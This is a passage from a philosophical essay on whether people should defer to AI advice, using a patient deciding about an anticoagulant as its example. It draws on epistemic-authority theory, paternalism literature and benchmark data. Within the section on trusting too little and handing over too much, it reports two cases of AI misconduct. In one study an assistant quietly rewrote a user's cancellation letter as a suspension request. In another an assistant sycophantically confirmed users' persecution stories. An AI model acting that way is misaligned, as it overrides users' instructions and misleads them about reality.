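A defender of the argument can reply that Mara should have set aside her own estimate of 10 per cent. Linda Zagzebski holds a view of this kind, adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of practical and political authority. According to Raz's normal justification thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the other would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following that person's directives than by relying on her own judgment.

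In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski applies this to belief. Another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a belief that survives my own reflection by adopting theirs than by trying to work out the answer myself. Once I make that judgement, the authority's belief replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them, which Zagzebski calls the preemption thesis. She thinks that even thermometers and GPS systems are authorities in this sense, so an AI need not have a mind to be one.

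The main argument for preemption is based on track records. If the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time and Mara 65 per cent, she will be right 90 per cent of the time by always following it, but only 85 per cent if she overrules it in a random fifth of cases. There is also a worry that a layperson who adds her own reasons to an expert's verdict counts them twice, because the expert has usually considered them already.

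Christoph Jäger objects in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that the preemption thesis has especially bad results when a person and an authority already agree. For example, a nurse might know exactly why a drug is dangerous for a patient. The thesis would require her to give up those grounds and believe the drug is dangerous because the doctor does. Her belief would still be true, but she would be less likely to notice if the patient's condition changed and the doctor's view no longer applied. That is a serious loss if autonomy involves responding to new evidence.

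In *To preempt or not to preempt*, Jennifer Lackey argues against any general policy on whether to add an authority's reasons to our own or to replace ours with them, which is called preemption. She also thinks preemption can trap people in corrupt communities, because they have learned to set aside the reasons they would need to question a bad authority. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (Lackey 2021) extends the criticism to experts who exploit people's trust. Benson's version of *Gaslight* illustrates the danger even without a predator. The husband is a sincere doctor who knows more medicine than his wife, and she replaces her own reasons with his, as preemption recommends.

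Hexsel defends a narrower thesis, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases, and denies that this leaves her at the mercy of predatory experts. Much depends on which cases are in the range. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, offers a useful list for AI. A user should withhold or revisit deference if:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved reliable;
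- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it;
- she has reasons of her own that it plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, Lange thinks the user should defer. Lange presents AI advice as one reason among others, and offers this view as an alternative to preemption. In practice it is close to Hexsel's position, since on both views the user should defer by default and look for exceptions.

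Lange also argues that AI makes the old objections to preemption more serious, because AI systems give no accessible reasons and show no hesitation. This applies more to a program that classifies scans than to a conversational assistant, which will give Mara as many reasons as she asks for. But the assistant's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so a fluent explanation is a weak safeguard.

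### When the user knows something the AI does not

An invented example shows how much the exceptions can matter. In 80 per cent of cases, the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time and the user 65 per cent. In the other 20 per cent, the user knows something the assistant does not, such as a symptom she has not mentioned, and she is right 95 per cent of the time while the assistant is right only 50 per cent.

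| The user's policy | Accuracy in ordinary cases | Accuracy with private knowledge | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Never defer | 65% | 95% | 71% |
| Defer except when she has private knowledge | 90% | 95% | 91% |

The assistant is more reliable overall, by 82 per cent to 71, but always deferring to it is not the best policy. The track-record argument depended on the assumption that the user could not tell when the assistant was likely to be wrong. Double counting is also no longer a worry, because the assistant never took her knowledge into account.

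Whether the AI is "more reliable on this question" depends on which other questions we group with it. The assistant is more reliable on anticoagulants in general, but it may not be on anticoagulants for a woman who takes a painkiller missing from the assistant's information. Fischer and Ravizza had a similar difficulty in deciding which process counts as the mechanism.

The user also has to recognise when she has private knowledge, and people easily convince themselves that their own case is special. Overruling the assistant in an ordinary case lowers her chance of being right by 25 percentage points. If she recognises every case in which she has private knowledge, selective deference is better than constant deference as long as she overrules the assistant in fewer than 45 per cent of ordinary cases. If she recognises only half of the cases in which she has private knowledge, the limit falls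 to 22.5 per cent. These limits leave a fair amount of room for error, but an overconfident user could exceed them.

She could often do better by telling the assistant what she knows and asking again, as Lange suggests. If the information raised the assistant's accuracy in those cases above 95 per cent, she would do best by deferring every time. A good assistant would ask Mara about other medicines before quoting her a bleeding risk.

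The example also shows why disagreement is poor evidence of a failure to respond to reasons. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and, within each kind of case, the user's errors are independent of the assistant's. They will disagree in about 404 of every 1,000 cases. The user will be right in 147 of these, including 95 in which she has private knowledge. An assistant that blamed her for every disagreement would often blame her when she had relevant information it lacked.

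### Being reliable and having evidence of it

Suppose a stranger who happens to be a leading cardiologist tells Mara that she should take the drug. A normative reason can exist without being noticed, so in one sense his expertise gives her a reason to believe him. But if nothing he says or wears reveals his job, she shows no lack of judgement by ignoring him. Weimer's condition requires people to respond to available evidence, and she has no evidence of his expertise.

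The AI's greater reliability is therefore a reason for belief only in a sense that does little to support the conclusion. Mara failed in a way that bears on her autonomy only if she had good evidence of the AI's reliability and could not respond to it. Zagzebski's theory supports this correction, because it makes authority depend on the layperson's own conscientious judgement. Zagzebski (2017) explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that being conscientious means using one's mind as well as one can to try to find out what is true. A conscientious person with no evidence about an AI has no basis for treating it as an authority, however accurate it is.

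*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it says because it is an authority. The tension is manageable if evidence about the question is kept separate from evidence about who is an authority on it. For example, Mara might set aside her hunches about clotting when she listens to a cardiologist, but she can't set aside her evidence that he is a cardiologist, because that evidence is her reason for listening to him.

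A user could judge an AI's reliability partly from benchmark results. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields including health, law and business. In the results available at the end of October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68 per cent of questions correctly. The test also measures guessing through a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 4 and 11 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 per cent at maximum effort, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy.

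A rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of a model's answers are wrong. The test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, makes it possible to work out how often a model is wrong when it does answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, or roughly a quarter of those it answered definitely. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it was right on about 59 per cent and wrong on about 5 per cent, or one definite answer in 14. Claude Fable 5.1 knew more, but its answers were less trustworthy. Contrary to Lange's worry, some models do indicate when a question is beyond their knowledge, but users need to know which models do this.

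The rates also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. The 51 per cent figure is not comparable with November's 59 per cent, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy. Because the questions are so hard, the results are a poor guide to how often an assistant would get a standard stroke score wrong, and even a perfect result would not show that it knew anything about Mara's kidneys.

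*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further, denying that AI systems can have genuine expertise and that people are obliged to rely on an AI because it is highly accurate. Expertise may require more than accuracy, but an AI's lack of expertise does not give Mara a reason to dismiss it when she has good evidence that it is accurate. For example, a driver who ignores a reliable GPS because it isn't a genuine expert is still likely to get lost.

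### Advice about facts and advice about what to do

The assistant is reporting facts when it tells Mara about the 25 strokes and the 12 bleeds, but its advice to take the drug also assumes something about how bad those outcomes are for her. Knowledge of cardiology may establish the figures, but not how much she minds a bleed.

Mara in version A can therefore accept all of the assistant's figures and still reject its advice. The assistant's reliability gave her a reason to believe the figures, and she has responded to that reason. The argument applies to practical advice only if the AI is also more reliable about how the outcomes matter to her.

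Rejecting expert AI advice might be a failure to respond to reasons in some cases. An assistant that had talked with Mara for years might predict better than she could which choice she would later regret, and Raz's thesis, which was originally about action, would then seem to give the assistant authority over what she does. But Raz added a condition of independence: a person has authority over a matter only if getting it right is more important than deciding it for oneself. That condition is easy to meet for the dose of a drug but much harder to meet for a choice between two serious risks to one's own body, since deciding such things is a large part of running one's own life. Mara could still learn from the assistant's prediction, as she might from a sister who knows her well, without letting it settle the matter.

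### Mara's distrust in version D

In version D, Mara distrusts the assistant about her own case, where its claim to authority is weakest. It has no access to her records, only to what she has typed. If none of its questions covered the painkiller, she may be right to treat her case as one of the 20 per cent.

Giving the AI's advice no weight at all is harder to defend. She would be right to do so if its answers about her were no better than chance, but most of what it tells her follows from her age and blood pressure, which she knows, and general medical facts, which she accepts. She could add up the stroke score herself and look up the risk in the leaflet. Someone who distrusts a speaker but can check the steps of the argument has reason to check them rather than ignore them.

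Mara's distrust also can't fully explain her refusal, because her cardiologist recommended the drug before the assistant said anything. Lange allows a user not to defer to an AI when a comparable authority disagrees with it, but here the authority agrees. If Mara would believe the same figures from her cardiologist, he should go through them with her, and her response to him will be more informative than her response to a machine she had no reason to trust. If she has already heard them from him and believes them, something else must explain her refusal, perhaps a preference like the one in version A.

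The best test of Mara's distrust is whether evidence that the assistant is reliable would change it. She could get such evidence by asking it questions she already knows the answers to, or by comparing its advice with a pharmacist's. If she would trust it more when it is right and less when it is wrong, she is responding to the relevant reasons, even if she trusts it very little now. If no record, however good, could raise her trust, she would be closer to version B. A user who believed everything the assistant said, whatever its record, would have the same fault.

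### Trusting too little and handing over too much

Experiments have found both faults. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster, which is a clear failure to respond to a track record. But in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People do not seem to have a fixed bias against machines, so it would be rash to attribute a particular user's distrust to one.

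People can also lose control of a decision through inattention. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, ran an experiment with 360 participants in which some asked for a cancellation letter and the assistant wrote one requesting a suspension instead. Of those who received this letter, 75 per cent sent it, including 11 who reported that they still meant to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent carried out their decision. Some who sent the altered letter may have come to prefer a suspension, but the 11 clearly had not, and open resistance would have been better for them.

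Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using an AI to classify the conversations. In some conversations, users called the assistant "Master" or asked its permission for everyday decisions, and told it that it knew better than they did.

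Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in personal matters, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Signs that a distortion had actually occurred were much rarer. Some users, for example, regretted sending messages the assistant had written and said "it wasn't me". The figures for actual distortion are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

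Sharma and colleagues treat deference as disempowering only when it leaves the user with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect her values. Patients, for example, sensibly treat doctors as authorities. This view fits the distinction between facts and advice. Mara loses nothing by taking a reliable assistant's word for a stroke rate, but if she asks it whether she ought to mind bleeding more than strokes and adopts its answer, she has let it make a judgement that she was better placed to make.

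The study also found that when the assistant distorted reality, it most often did so by agreeing with the user. For example, it validated stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In version B, Mara might find an assistant that agreed the tracing was a fake. She would then be following AI advice while being less responsive to reasons than before. She might also be pleased with the advice, since users who rated their conversations approved more often than usual of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Accepting an AI's advice, or being happy with it, is therefore not good evidence of autonomy.

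### A right to refuse AI diagnosis

Some patients object to an AI's involvement before it has given any advice. In 2020, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed that patients should have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning and to insist that a physician do both. They based this right on the physician's role in helping patients form and act on their preferences, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and rational concerns about how AI in health care will affect society.

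The last ground for rejecting the advice does not depend on whether the AI is right. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) say that the right to a second opinion is best justified as protecting the citizen as a political actor, provided her concerns are rational and meet the standards of public reason. A patient could agree that an AI reads scans better than her doctor does and still refuse it because she does not want a health service without doctors. She would have taken the AI's reliability into account and acted on a different reason. Ploug also observes, in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, that patients place different values on accuracy, bias and the part AI plays in their care.

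The rationality proviso is awkward because someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion before honouring her refusal. Basing the right on autonomy or on respect for a plurality of values would be simpler. The right would still need limits, for instance where honouring it would cost too much or deprive other patients of adequate care.

Ploug and Holm came to think that the right to refuse AI has weaknesses as a protection against inaccurate or biased diagnosis. A patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but does nothing to correct them. She also loses its benefits, and as those grow she may feel unable to refuse. They therefore argue for a right to a second opinion, which could come from another, independent AI. Independence matters because agreement between two systems is better evidence when their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no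 questions and their errors are unrelated, they are right in about 99 per cent of the cases where they agree. If they always make the same errors, perhaps because they learned from the same data, they are right in only 90 per cent of those cases.

The law is less definite about whether patients can refuse the use of AI in their care. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds no explicit right to refuse automated medical decisions in European Union or Council of Europe law. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that patients can generally refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of the AI behind it. It is less clear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their samples.

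Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, deny that patients have an absolute right to prohibit every form of AI assistance. They distinguish a claim to be free of unwanted AI involvement, which can be strong, from a claim that a hospital should maintain a separate service without AI, which is harder to justify. The distinction is sound in principle but may be hard to maintain. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* points out that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative. Temsah and colleagues also note that patients from groups poorly represented in a model's data may have good grounds for doubting that it works for people like them. Refusing it can then be a rational response to uncertain evidence.

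Mara's distrust in version D raises only the easier kind of claim. She declines to take an assistant's word about her heart, but she isn't asking the clinic to run a second service for her. Her cardiologist can still go through the figures with her himself.

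## What these accounts imply about deferring to a poor choice

Suppose Mara's cardiologist goes through the figures with her and still thinks she is making a mistake. Should he accept her refusal, and should the assistant help her plan without the drug? The answers depend partly on whether she can respond to the reasons for and against the drug, and whether she has used that capacity well this time.

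### When a competent person chooses badly

A variation on version A separates the two. Mara understands risk well, but she reads the leaflet in a hurry. She sees that 1,000 people like her would have 12 strokes and 19 major bleeds in a year on the drug. She refuses it because she decides that a treatment with more bleeds than strokes can't be worth taking. She has compared the wrong numbers. Without the drug there would be 37 strokes and 7 bleeds, so the drug cuts the total from 44 to 31. She would see this at once if somebody pointed it out.

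On a capacity view, Mara's refusal is still protected. Knutzen holds that people's right to make bad choices about their own lives depends on having the relevant capacity, whether or not they exercise it, so they keep the right even when they choose badly. He also requires a minimum of understanding, which Mara seems to have, since she knows what the drug does and roughly how often.

If a view required her to exercise the capacity well, she would lose the protection as soon as she misread the leaflet. Orthonomy, or right rule, would have this result if anyone used it to decide whom to leave alone, but Pettit and Smith offered it only as an ideal.

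A drawback of the capacity view is that it protects a careless slip as firmly as a careful refusal. Knutzen reduces this problem by using Stephen Darwall's distinction between recognition respect and appraisal respect. Mara is owed recognition respect because she is able to choose, while appraisal respect depends on how well she chooses. Her cardiologist can therefore think poorly of her reasoning, and tell her so, without taking the decision away from her.

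In *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, Roberts (2017) proposes that we stop asking whether choices are autonomous. Bioethicists use the word in so many ways that Roberts thinks competence would better protect people from paternalism. This would simplify the cardiologist's task, but the court cases about disbelief show that people dispute competence too. Roberts also grants the right to non-interference once a person has demonstrated competence, whereas English law protects patients more by presuming capacity and requiring others to show that it is missing.

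### When the capacity is missing

In version B, Mara may be unable to respond to evidence about her heart. It does not follow that anyone may make her take the drug. Culver and Gert, in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, argue that a patient's incompetence does not by itself justify overruling a refusal. They also make the more contentious claim that doctors may sometimes overrule a competent patient. Knutzen leaves room for this by treating the protection against being overruled as strong but not absolute.

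*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) explains why an incompetent person's refusal can still matter. In its example, Bob and Carl both need a feeding tube and refuse the operation. Bob understands the risks and benefits and doesn't think the operation is worth it. Carl is confused about where he is and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, so somebody else has to decide for him. That person may still rightly decide against the operation because Carl doesn't want it. Forcing a treatment on someone can do more harm than the treatment does good, especially if the treatment needs his continuing cooperation, as dialysis does. Groll adds that getting his way may be good for Carl in itself, because a person can lack the competence to make a medical decision and still have some idea of how his life should go.

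An anticoagulant works only if the patient keeps taking it. Each year it prevents a stroke in about one of every 40 patients like Mara, so preventing one stroke by force would mean making about 40 people take their tablets for a year. Carl may starve without his feeding tube, yet Groll leaves open whether forcing him would be justified. The case for forcing Mara is much weaker, and it would be weak even if her refusal had no claim to respect as an autonomous choice. If forced, she would probably also stop seeing her doctors.

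A person might also lose one right and keep another. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum divide competence into two rights. One is a power to alter claims, which a patient uses when she consents to surgery and so waives her claim against interference. The other is a claim against paternalism. If the two rest on different capacities, someone too confused to give valid consent might still have some claim not to be treated against her will.

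### Berlin's fear of the rational self

Theories that connect self-government with reason have a bad political reputation, which they owe largely to the philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin. In a lecture of 1958, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin contrasted negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by others, with positive liberty, which is being one's own master. Berlin thought that the second idea had turned into its opposite by a series of steps:

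1. People notice that they can be slaves to their passions as well as to other people.
2. They divide themselves into a part that ought to rule, usually reason, and a part that needs discipline.
3. They call the ruling part the real self.
4. Somebody else claims to know what the real self wants.
5. He concludes that when he forces people to do it, he is giving them what they have really chosen, so he is not coercing them at all.

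Berlin objected to passing off coercion for a person's own good as that person's own choice. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. He did not object to all such coercion, and accepted that it may sometimes benefit the person coerced.

One explanation of why Mara fails to govern herself in version B is that she wants to do what she has good reason to do, so in a sense she never authorised her refusal. It would be easy, but mistaken, to infer that she has authorised the drug. A man who signs a contract while too drunk to understand it may not have bound himself, but he hasn't signed the opposite contract either. Anyone who accepts the explanation should therefore still say that forcing Mara to take her tablets would be coercion, and that only its benefits could justify it.

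Christman raises a similar worry, that capacity accounts would match each person's protection to her degree of competence and invite the state to steer people towards the true and the good. Knutzen replies that the threshold for protection can be low, and that people above it can have equal rights even though some are more competent than others. Believers in equality already ignore many such differences. There may also be moral reasons not to look too closely at how competent people are once they have passed the threshold, a practice the philosopher Ian Carter calls opacity respect. Nor does a definition of autonomy settle who may promote it, since a formal theorist could just as easily want the state to promote critical reflection.

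This shows that coercion does not follow from the capacity view, but it does not fully answer Berlin, whose main claim was about history. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* explains that Berlin thought both positive and negative liberty could be misused, but that people had in fact used positive liberty more often to excuse oppression. People can misuse an idea without reasoning validly from it, so defenders of the capacity view need safeguards against misuse as well as arguments.

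Opacity respect is the most useful of Knutzen's safeguards, because it limits what powerful institutions may ask about people. It is also a reason for an assistant not to reassess a user's competence whenever she rejects its advice. Knutzen is mainly concerned with the state, but a company whose assistant advises millions of people is more like a state than a friend in this respect.

Knutzen concedes that if most adults turned out to lack the capacity most of the time, he would see no principled objection to treating them like children, only practical ones. He thinks our picture of ourselves as responsible can support a principled objection even if it is slightly idealised, as long as it is not badly wrong. So adults' protection from such treatment depends partly on facts about human psychology. Anyone who shares Berlin's fear will dislike this, but it is hard to see how a theory could explain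 why adults have more protection than small children without depending on some such fact.

### Feinberg and Groll on whose will decides

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to say when interference is legitimate without judging what people choose. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he defended the view usually called soft paternalism, on which the state may stop someone from harming himself only if his conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or if a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is. In the standard example, which comes from Mill, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and you may hold him back only long enough to warn him.

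Feinberg's view deals well with version B, in which Mara misread the leaflet. Her false belief makes her refusal less voluntary, so her cardiologist can insist on checking that she has understood the numbers, but then he has to accept her answer. In version C, her dread may also make her refusal less voluntary. Feinberg also thought that a choice must be more fully voluntary if the possible harm is grave and irreversible. That is sensible, but a doctor could abuse it by raising the standard whenever a patient disagreed with him. A fair version would apply the same standard if Mara accepted the drug, since a major bleed can be grave and irreversible too.

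Groll is less concerned with whether the doctor interferes than with how the doctor takes the patient's will into account. When Bob refuses, his will is what Groll calls structurally decisive. It excludes the question of what is good for Bob from the doctor's deliberation, so it does not have to outweigh his good. Carl's will can be at most substantially decisive, as one part of his good that is perhaps large enough to outweigh the rest.

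It follows that someone can do exactly what another person wants and still fail to respect him. In Groll's example, Sabina pays off her friend Ernest's debts without considering whether he would want her to. He does want her to, but only by luck, and Groll still thinks her attitude is paternalistic. Likewise, suppose Mara's cardiologist weighs the strokes, the bleeds and the distress of an argument, and leaves her alone because that comes out slightly ahead. He has treated her as if she were Carl. An assistant would do the same if it estimated how much each request would benefit the user, added something for respecting her wishes, and helped only when the total was high enough. It would help Mara in version A, but would stop if the figures for the drug improved enough.

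Groll also explains why knowing more does not give someone the right to decide. You have less reason to believe an expert's claim as evidence against it grows, but a demand from someone with the authority to make it can bind you even if you know that no good will come of it. An assistant could know far more than Mara about anticoagulants, and she might be unreasonable not to believe it, but the decision would still be hers. Groll regards paternalism as only presumptively objectionable, so even a competent person's will may not always exclude other considerations.

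Version C is awkward for Groll because Mara wants to take the drug but can't bring herself to, and it is unclear which of these is her will. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, helps here by distinguishing non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments, from sovereignty, which is having the final say. Enoch imagines giving in to a dessert while on a diet and having his son take it away. The son brings his father's life closer to his commitments but deprives him of the final say. Mara's daughter would do the same if she crushed the tablet into her mother's porridge, and she would also be deceiving her. If she sat with Mara at breakfast because Mara had asked her to, she would serve both values.

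### Arguing with someone who has decided

An adviser who may not interfere can still try to change someone's mind. Groll says respecting Bob's decision is consistent with trying to persuade him. Cholbi (2016) notes that Mill, who ruled out compulsion, allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating.

Julian Savulescu thinks doctors should judge what is best for the patient, all things considered, and often have a duty to argue for it rationally, but should not force it on her. He calls this view rational non-interventional paternalism. Doctors can't avoid value judgements by supplying only facts, because medicine involves them anyway. Patients can also be mistaken about what is valuable, and a doctor who keeps quiet then does nothing to help them choose well.

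The anaesthetist Madder, in *Existential autonomy*, objects that this undermines the importance of the patient's own choice. Madder wants doctors to say which course is medically best, but otherwise to help patients decide for themselves. The two views differ less than their names suggest, since both leave the decision with the patient. They do differ in version A, where the disagreement is about how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, which is not a purely medical question. Savulescu's doctor could still tell Mara that many people recover fully from a bleed in the gut, whereas a stroke often leaves a lasting disability. That is a good reason for her to reconsider her weighting, and it would be a pity if respect for her choice kept him from mentioning it. Savulescu seems right, provided the doctor can offer a reason and not merely a different preference.

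But even a good argument can be disrespectful. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of her agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to deal with. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but holds that it is wrong, when it is, because it goes against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning that it interferes in someone's inquiry for the good of that inquiry. An adviser who pressed an argument on Mara while she was still reading the leaflet might be interfering in this way.

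Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, is more favourable to persuasion, at least on moral matters, and treats it as an essential way of recognising that other people are rational agents. Tsai and Galley may both be right, about different stages of a conversation. The cardiologist treats Mara as able to assess an argument when he first gives it to her, but by the fifth time he is treating her as someone who has failed to assess it. He would be entitled to raise the subject again after news of a minor stroke, since that is a reason she has not yet weighed. The appeal to the person's will adds the rule that Mara can ask him to stop.

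These limits matter more for an assistant than for a person, because an assistant never tires of the subject and can make far more claims in one conversation. If it kept arguing until Mara gave in, nobody could tell whether a reason or the number of claims had persuaded her.

### What an assistant can do for Mara

An assistant has roughly six options when a user announces a choice it thinks is poor. It can tell her the relevant facts, ask about her reasons, argue once for another choice, keep arguing, help with a warning, or decline to help. The first four put increasing pressure on her, while the last two concern what the assistant does once she has made up her mind. The views discussed here have fairly clear implications for Mara's request for a plan without the drug, although nobody who held them wrote about it.

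| Version | Knutzen, Feinberg and Groll | Savulescu | Tsai |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she prefers the stroke risk | Inform, then help | Argue once if there is a reason she has not considered, then help | Inform and help, but do not argue on as if she had not thought about it |
| B: she thinks the tracing is a fake | Inform, ask and argue, then help with a warning; her refusal has a weaker claim to respect | Keep arguing while there is new evidence to offer | Argue with care, because she may hear distrust even if it is justified |
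| C: dread stops her | Ask what would make the tablet easier to take, and help with that | No need to argue, because she agrees | Ask; further argument would imply that she had not understood |
| D: she distrusts the assistant | Inform in steps she can check, then help with a warning | Argue once from those steps, and suggest she talk to her cardiologist | Inform, then leave the matter to her and people she trusts |

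None of these views gives the assistant a good reason to decline, but none strictly forbids it. A right against interference doesn't include a right to other people's help, and a surgeon may refuse to perform an operation he thinks harmful without forcing anything on the patient. But if the assistant declined, Mara would still be off the drug and would know less about how to live without it. If it withheld the plan in order to change her mind, it would also be using her need for help to pressure her, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the decision to her.

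A good plan would cover the signs of a stroke, what to do if she notices one, and how to control her blood pressure. The warning could give her yearly risk with and without the drug, just once. The plan could also list events that should make her reconsider, such as a minor stroke or a change in her other medicines. That would help her keep her decision under review, as Weimer requires, without anyone reopening the argument every week.

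In version B, the assistant should not agree that the tracing is a fake, even if she wants it to. It can help her prepare for a stroke without endorsing her reason for refusing the drug. It should also encourage her to talk to someone who can examine her, because the assistant should not be the one to decide whether she lacks capacity.

### What developers tell their assistants

AI companies have written rules for cases like this. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to weigh a person's welfare against her autonomy when she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. When Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it may voice its concerns but should respect her wishes. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells the assistant to be less strict when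 the only possible harm is to the user. The assistant should acknowledge her right to make her own choices, tell her about the risks, and point her to help.

Both sets of rules favour helping with a warning over declining. Neither makes the user's protection depend on whether she has chosen well, so in that respect they fit the capacity view. But the rules describe weighing autonomy against danger, which is closer to how Groll would treat Carl than to how he would treat Bob, because a large enough danger can outweigh autonomy however competent the user is. A developer could reply that an assistant seldom knows whether it is talking to someone like Bob or someone like Carl. That is a reasonable defence of caution about grave and immediate dangers, but it is less persuasive for a risk of 3.7 per cent a year that a patient has already discussed with her cardiologist.

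Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built HumanAgencyBench to measure how far assistants support their users' control over their own lives. Language models write the simulated users' messages and score the assistants' replies. Two of the six scores measure how well an assistant leaves important decisions to the user and how well it avoids trying to manipulate her values. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an assistant can support its users' agency relatively well overall and still push them towards different values.

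The score for deferring decisions would be of little use in judging how an assistant treats Mara, who has already decided and wants help with the consequences. The score for value manipulation is more relevant, at least to version A. A test closer to her case would simulate a user who hears the advice, rejects it and asks for help anyway. It would record whether the assistant repeats the same argument, and whether its plan for that user is as good as the one it would write for someone who took its advice.
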